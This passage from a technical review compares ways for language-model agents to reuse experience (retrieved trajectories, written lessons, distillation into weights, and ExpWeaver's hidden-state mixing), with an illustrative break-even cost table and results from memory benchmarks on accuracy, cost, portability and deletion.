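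On 494 software tasks that the student had not practiced, distillation raised the success rate from 4.6% to 8.8%. This gain of about 4 points nearly doubled a very low score, but it was less than a tenth of the 46-point gain on practiced tasks. The improvement was about the same whether or not the training data included the code repositories used in the new tasks, so the student probably learned general working habits more than facts about particular programs. Gou and colleagues did not test the original model on the new tasks with experience retrieved from the practiced ones.

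The method uses extra computation to reduce the number of attempts needed. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reached only 17.7% on the practiced software tasks with 9.6 times as many attempts. Reducing attempts matters when each one is a laboratory experiment or needs an expert to review it. But the teacher wrote about 172 million tokens, nearly three times the length of the original records. When it wrote about a sixteenth as much, distillation kept only 32% of the benefit.

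### ExpWeaver: experience as internal representations

A model can also receive experience as numbers instead of text. *ExpWeaver* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) stores each past attempt as a hidden state, the list of numbers a model computes internally as it processes a token. The model writes a short summary of the attempt and reads it back, and the program saves the hidden state at the summary's last token.

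When the model works on a new problem, the program searches this store before every token the model writes. It compares the current hidden state $h$ with the stored ones, takes the closest three and combines them into one vector $e$. It then mixes that vector into the hidden state:

$$h' = a \odot h + \sqrt{1-a^2} \odot (i \odot e),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gates $a$ and $i$ hold numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the experience gets in. At the start of training, $a$ is between 0.98 and 0.999. At 0.98, the stored experience has a weight of at most 0.2, so the model initially relies mostly on its own state. Reinforcement learning then trains the gates and the model together.

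Unlike retrieval, training experience into the model adds no text to the prompt. Search-R1, which trains a model to search for text, used 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens as a similar model trained without retrieval. ExpWeaver used only about 10% more tokens than a different method that retrieves nothing.

With Qwen2.5-3B, ExpWeaver averaged 78.3% on ten sets of general questions, mathematics problems and programming tasks, compared with 73.3% for Search-R1 and 73.1% for reinforcement learning without stored experience. ExpeL and ReasoningBank averaged about 61%, but they used a model that wasn't trained with reinforcement learning, which probably explains most of ExpWeaver's lead over them. None of the tests involved acting in an environment over many steps.

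The evidence for transfer is weak. Feng and colleagues trained ExpWeaver on the general tasks and tested it on chemistry questions about whether a molecule has a given property. It beat Search-R1 by about 8 points, which the abstract appears to report as a relative gain of 16.32%. But it scored only roughly 58%, about 84% of the 69.6% it scored after training on chemistry. The original model, with no training and no stored experience, scored 57.6% when prompted to reason step by step, so ExpWeaver's experience with general tasks seems to have helped very little with chemistry.

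*Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a different method, also called ExpWeaver, in which the agent decides while reasoning whether to consult its stored experience.

### When training becomes cheaper than retrieval

Training has a large one-off cost, while retrieved text adds a small cost to every task. If training costs $C$, retrieved text adds $r$ per task and the trained model costs an extra $s$ per task to run, training becomes cheaper after

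$$N = \frac{C}{r - s}$$

tasks. If $s$ is at least as large as $r$, training never pays for itself.

The figures in this example are invented. Training costs $300, including data preparation. Retrieved trajectories add 30,000 tokens to each task, counting every time the program resends them. At $1 per million tokens, retrieval costs 3 cents per task, so training becomes cheaper after 10,000 tasks. Each row below changes one assumption.

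| Change to the invented example | Saving per task from training | Tasks to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 cents | 10,000 |
| The trained model costs 1 cent more per task to run | 2 cents | 15,000 |
| The trained agent fails 2 more tasks in 100, and each failure costs $1 | 1 cent | 30,000 |
| The provider discounts repeated text by 80% | 0.6 cents | 50,000 |
| Lessons totaling 3,000 tokens replace the trajectories | 0.3 cents | 100,000 |

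The success rate can matter more than the price of tokens. In the third row, a drop of only two percentage points cancels most of the saving. The developer also has to count tasks between training runs, not over the agent's lifetime. If the environment changes every month and the model needs retraining each time, the agent has to do 10,000 tasks a month to break even.

The discount in the fourth row is useful for text that stays mostly the same, like ACE's playbook, but much less useful for an agent that retrieves new examples at every step.

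Real token counts vary widely. In Gupta and colleagues' AppWorld tests, each trajectory added about 100,000 tokens per task. At the invented price, those tokens would cost 10 cents per task, and training would pay for itself after 3,000 tasks.

Training can also save tokens by reducing the number of steps an agent takes. With the 14B model on ALFWorld, Ibrahim and colleagues measured about 54,000 tokens per game with hints in the prompt and 45,000 after training on hint-guided runs. The hints were only about 100 tokens long, and most of the saving came from the trained agent finishing in two fewer steps, each of which used nearly 3,000 tokens.

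Written lessons can save tokens in a similar way. In *Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026), a coding agent read a small set of trajectories and wrote about a hundred lines of instructions, for a one-off cost of a few dollars. With these instructions, models achieved most, and sometimes all, of the improvement from an expensive reasoning mode, while writing 2.7 to 6 times fewer tokens per task. The instructions lengthened the prompt, but the models no longer had to work out the same procedure each time.

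### Memory against no memory and the full history

Most of these results come from researchers testing their own methods. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, instead built a benchmark and compared simple versions of several common designs. Their agents do customer support, IT operations and personal assistance over series of four to six episodes. Some tasks depend on a fact from an earlier episode, such as an agreed refund. In the hardest tasks, the fact changes and the agent has to use the latest value.

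The table gives the range of success rates across the three kinds of work with gpt-4.1-mini. The costs are for the simplest customer-support tasks.

| Memory | Success when a fact has changed | Cost per 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $0.46 |
| Full history in the context | 95–100% | $1.26 |
| Retrieval by similarity | 35–70% | $0.73 |
| Summary, rewritten after each episode | 70–100% | $0.95 |
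| List of facts, with old values overwritten | 75–100% | $0.66 |
| List of facts plus retrieval | 50–80% | $1.11 |

The agent without memory scores zero by design, because it has no other way to learn the fact. Retrieval did poorly because it can return the old and new values together with nothing to show which is newer. Adding retrieval to the list of facts brought the outdated values back. The full history avoids this problem because it is in chronological order, but it was the most expensive option. Other designs gave 2.7 to 3.9 times as much improvement per extra dollar.

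Each score is based on only about 20 tasks. In a larger set of tests with three models, retrieval succeeded on 30% to 95% of tasks with changed facts, depending on the model, while the summaries and lists of facts succeeded on 70% to 100%. These tests cover facts about customers and systems, not lessons about how to do a job. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that repeated rewriting damaged lessons, but overwriting works well for a fact such as an address, where the new value should replace the old one.

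In 55 of the tasks with changed facts, the retrieved text included the correct value, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. The true number may be somewhat higher because the automatic check sometimes missed values that the agent had written in a different format.

*AMA-Bench* (2026) also found that, across six families of agent tasks, putting the full history in the context often gave the most accurate results, and specialized memory systems frequently did worse. The choice of memory system changed scores by up to 0.45 on a scale of 0 to 1, while moving from an 8B to a 32B model added only 0.038 on average. The researchers also propose their own memory system, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses in existing ones.

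Having a model read an agent's entire history for each request becomes impractical as the history grows. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) includes histories of more than 100 million tokens. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, sending one of these to a model would cost over $100 per request.

An agent can also keep both a full record and a compressed one. *Structured Distillation for Personalized Agent Memory* (2026) compared searches of the same history in its original wording and in a version 11 times shorter. Only the short version produced the answer to 42 queries, and only the original did so for 45 others. The best combined search ranked the right records slightly higher than the best search of the original alone.

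### Updating, moving and deleting memories

Besides accuracy and cost, the methods differ in how soon an agent can use new experience. Retrieval needs no training, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent can use a saved run on the next task. An agent can use a lesson only after a model has written it, and storing experience in weights requires another training run.

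Text is also easier to move to another model. GPT-4o's trajectories helped GPT-4o-mini on AppWorld, and lessons from Qwen3-32B helped Qwen3-8B. The benefit may change with the model, though, and *Reason Wide, Not Deep* tested its instructions only on the model they were made for. An adapter works only with the model it was trained for, so a developer who switches models has to train a new adapter. ExpWeaver's stored vectors are also tied to one model, although a new model could encode the saved summaries again.

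People can read and correct text, but Du points out that a user's birthday would be hard to find in a model's weights, let alone remove. *Always-On Agents* (2026) adds that editing a fact in the weights leaves no record of the old value, so the change is hard to reverse. The survey also cites a benchmark of long-term learning in which external memory did better than weight updates, and forgetting got worse as the interaction went on.

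Even when an agent stores experience as text, deleting the trajectory of a conversation at a user's request may not be enough, because lessons based on it may still contain the same information. A developer who has trained an adapter on the conversation can discard the adapter and train a new one without that conversation.

| | Retrieved trajectories | Written lessons | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
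| Speed of update | Ready for the next task | Ready once a model has written the lesson | Needs another training run |
| Cost per use | High, because whole runs are long | Lower, because the text is shorter | Usually lowest, unless a trained model writes advice into the prompt |
| One-off cost | Very low | Low: a few dollars in *Reason Wide, Not Deep* | High: preparing data and training |
| New kinds of task | Good if the pool has a relevant run | Good if the lesson applies and states its conditions | Poor in Ferraz and colleagues' tests, unless the model trained with retrieved runs |
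| Moving to another model | Easy, since any model can read the text | Easy, but the benefit may differ | Needs new training |
| Readability | Readable but long | Easiest to read | Not directly readable |
| Deletion | Delete the run | Delete every lesson based on the run | Retrain without the run |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests using retrieval for rare cases and training common patterns into the weights. The break-even calculation supports this, because training breaks even sooner on a common task. Saving full trajectories lets a developer write lessons from them or train a model on them later, whereas a full trajectory can't be recovered from a lesson or a set of weights.

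According to Du, most deployed agents use external stores that people can inspect. The commercial agent Manus partly fits this pattern, since the fixes for repetition that Ji describes change the model's input, not its weights.
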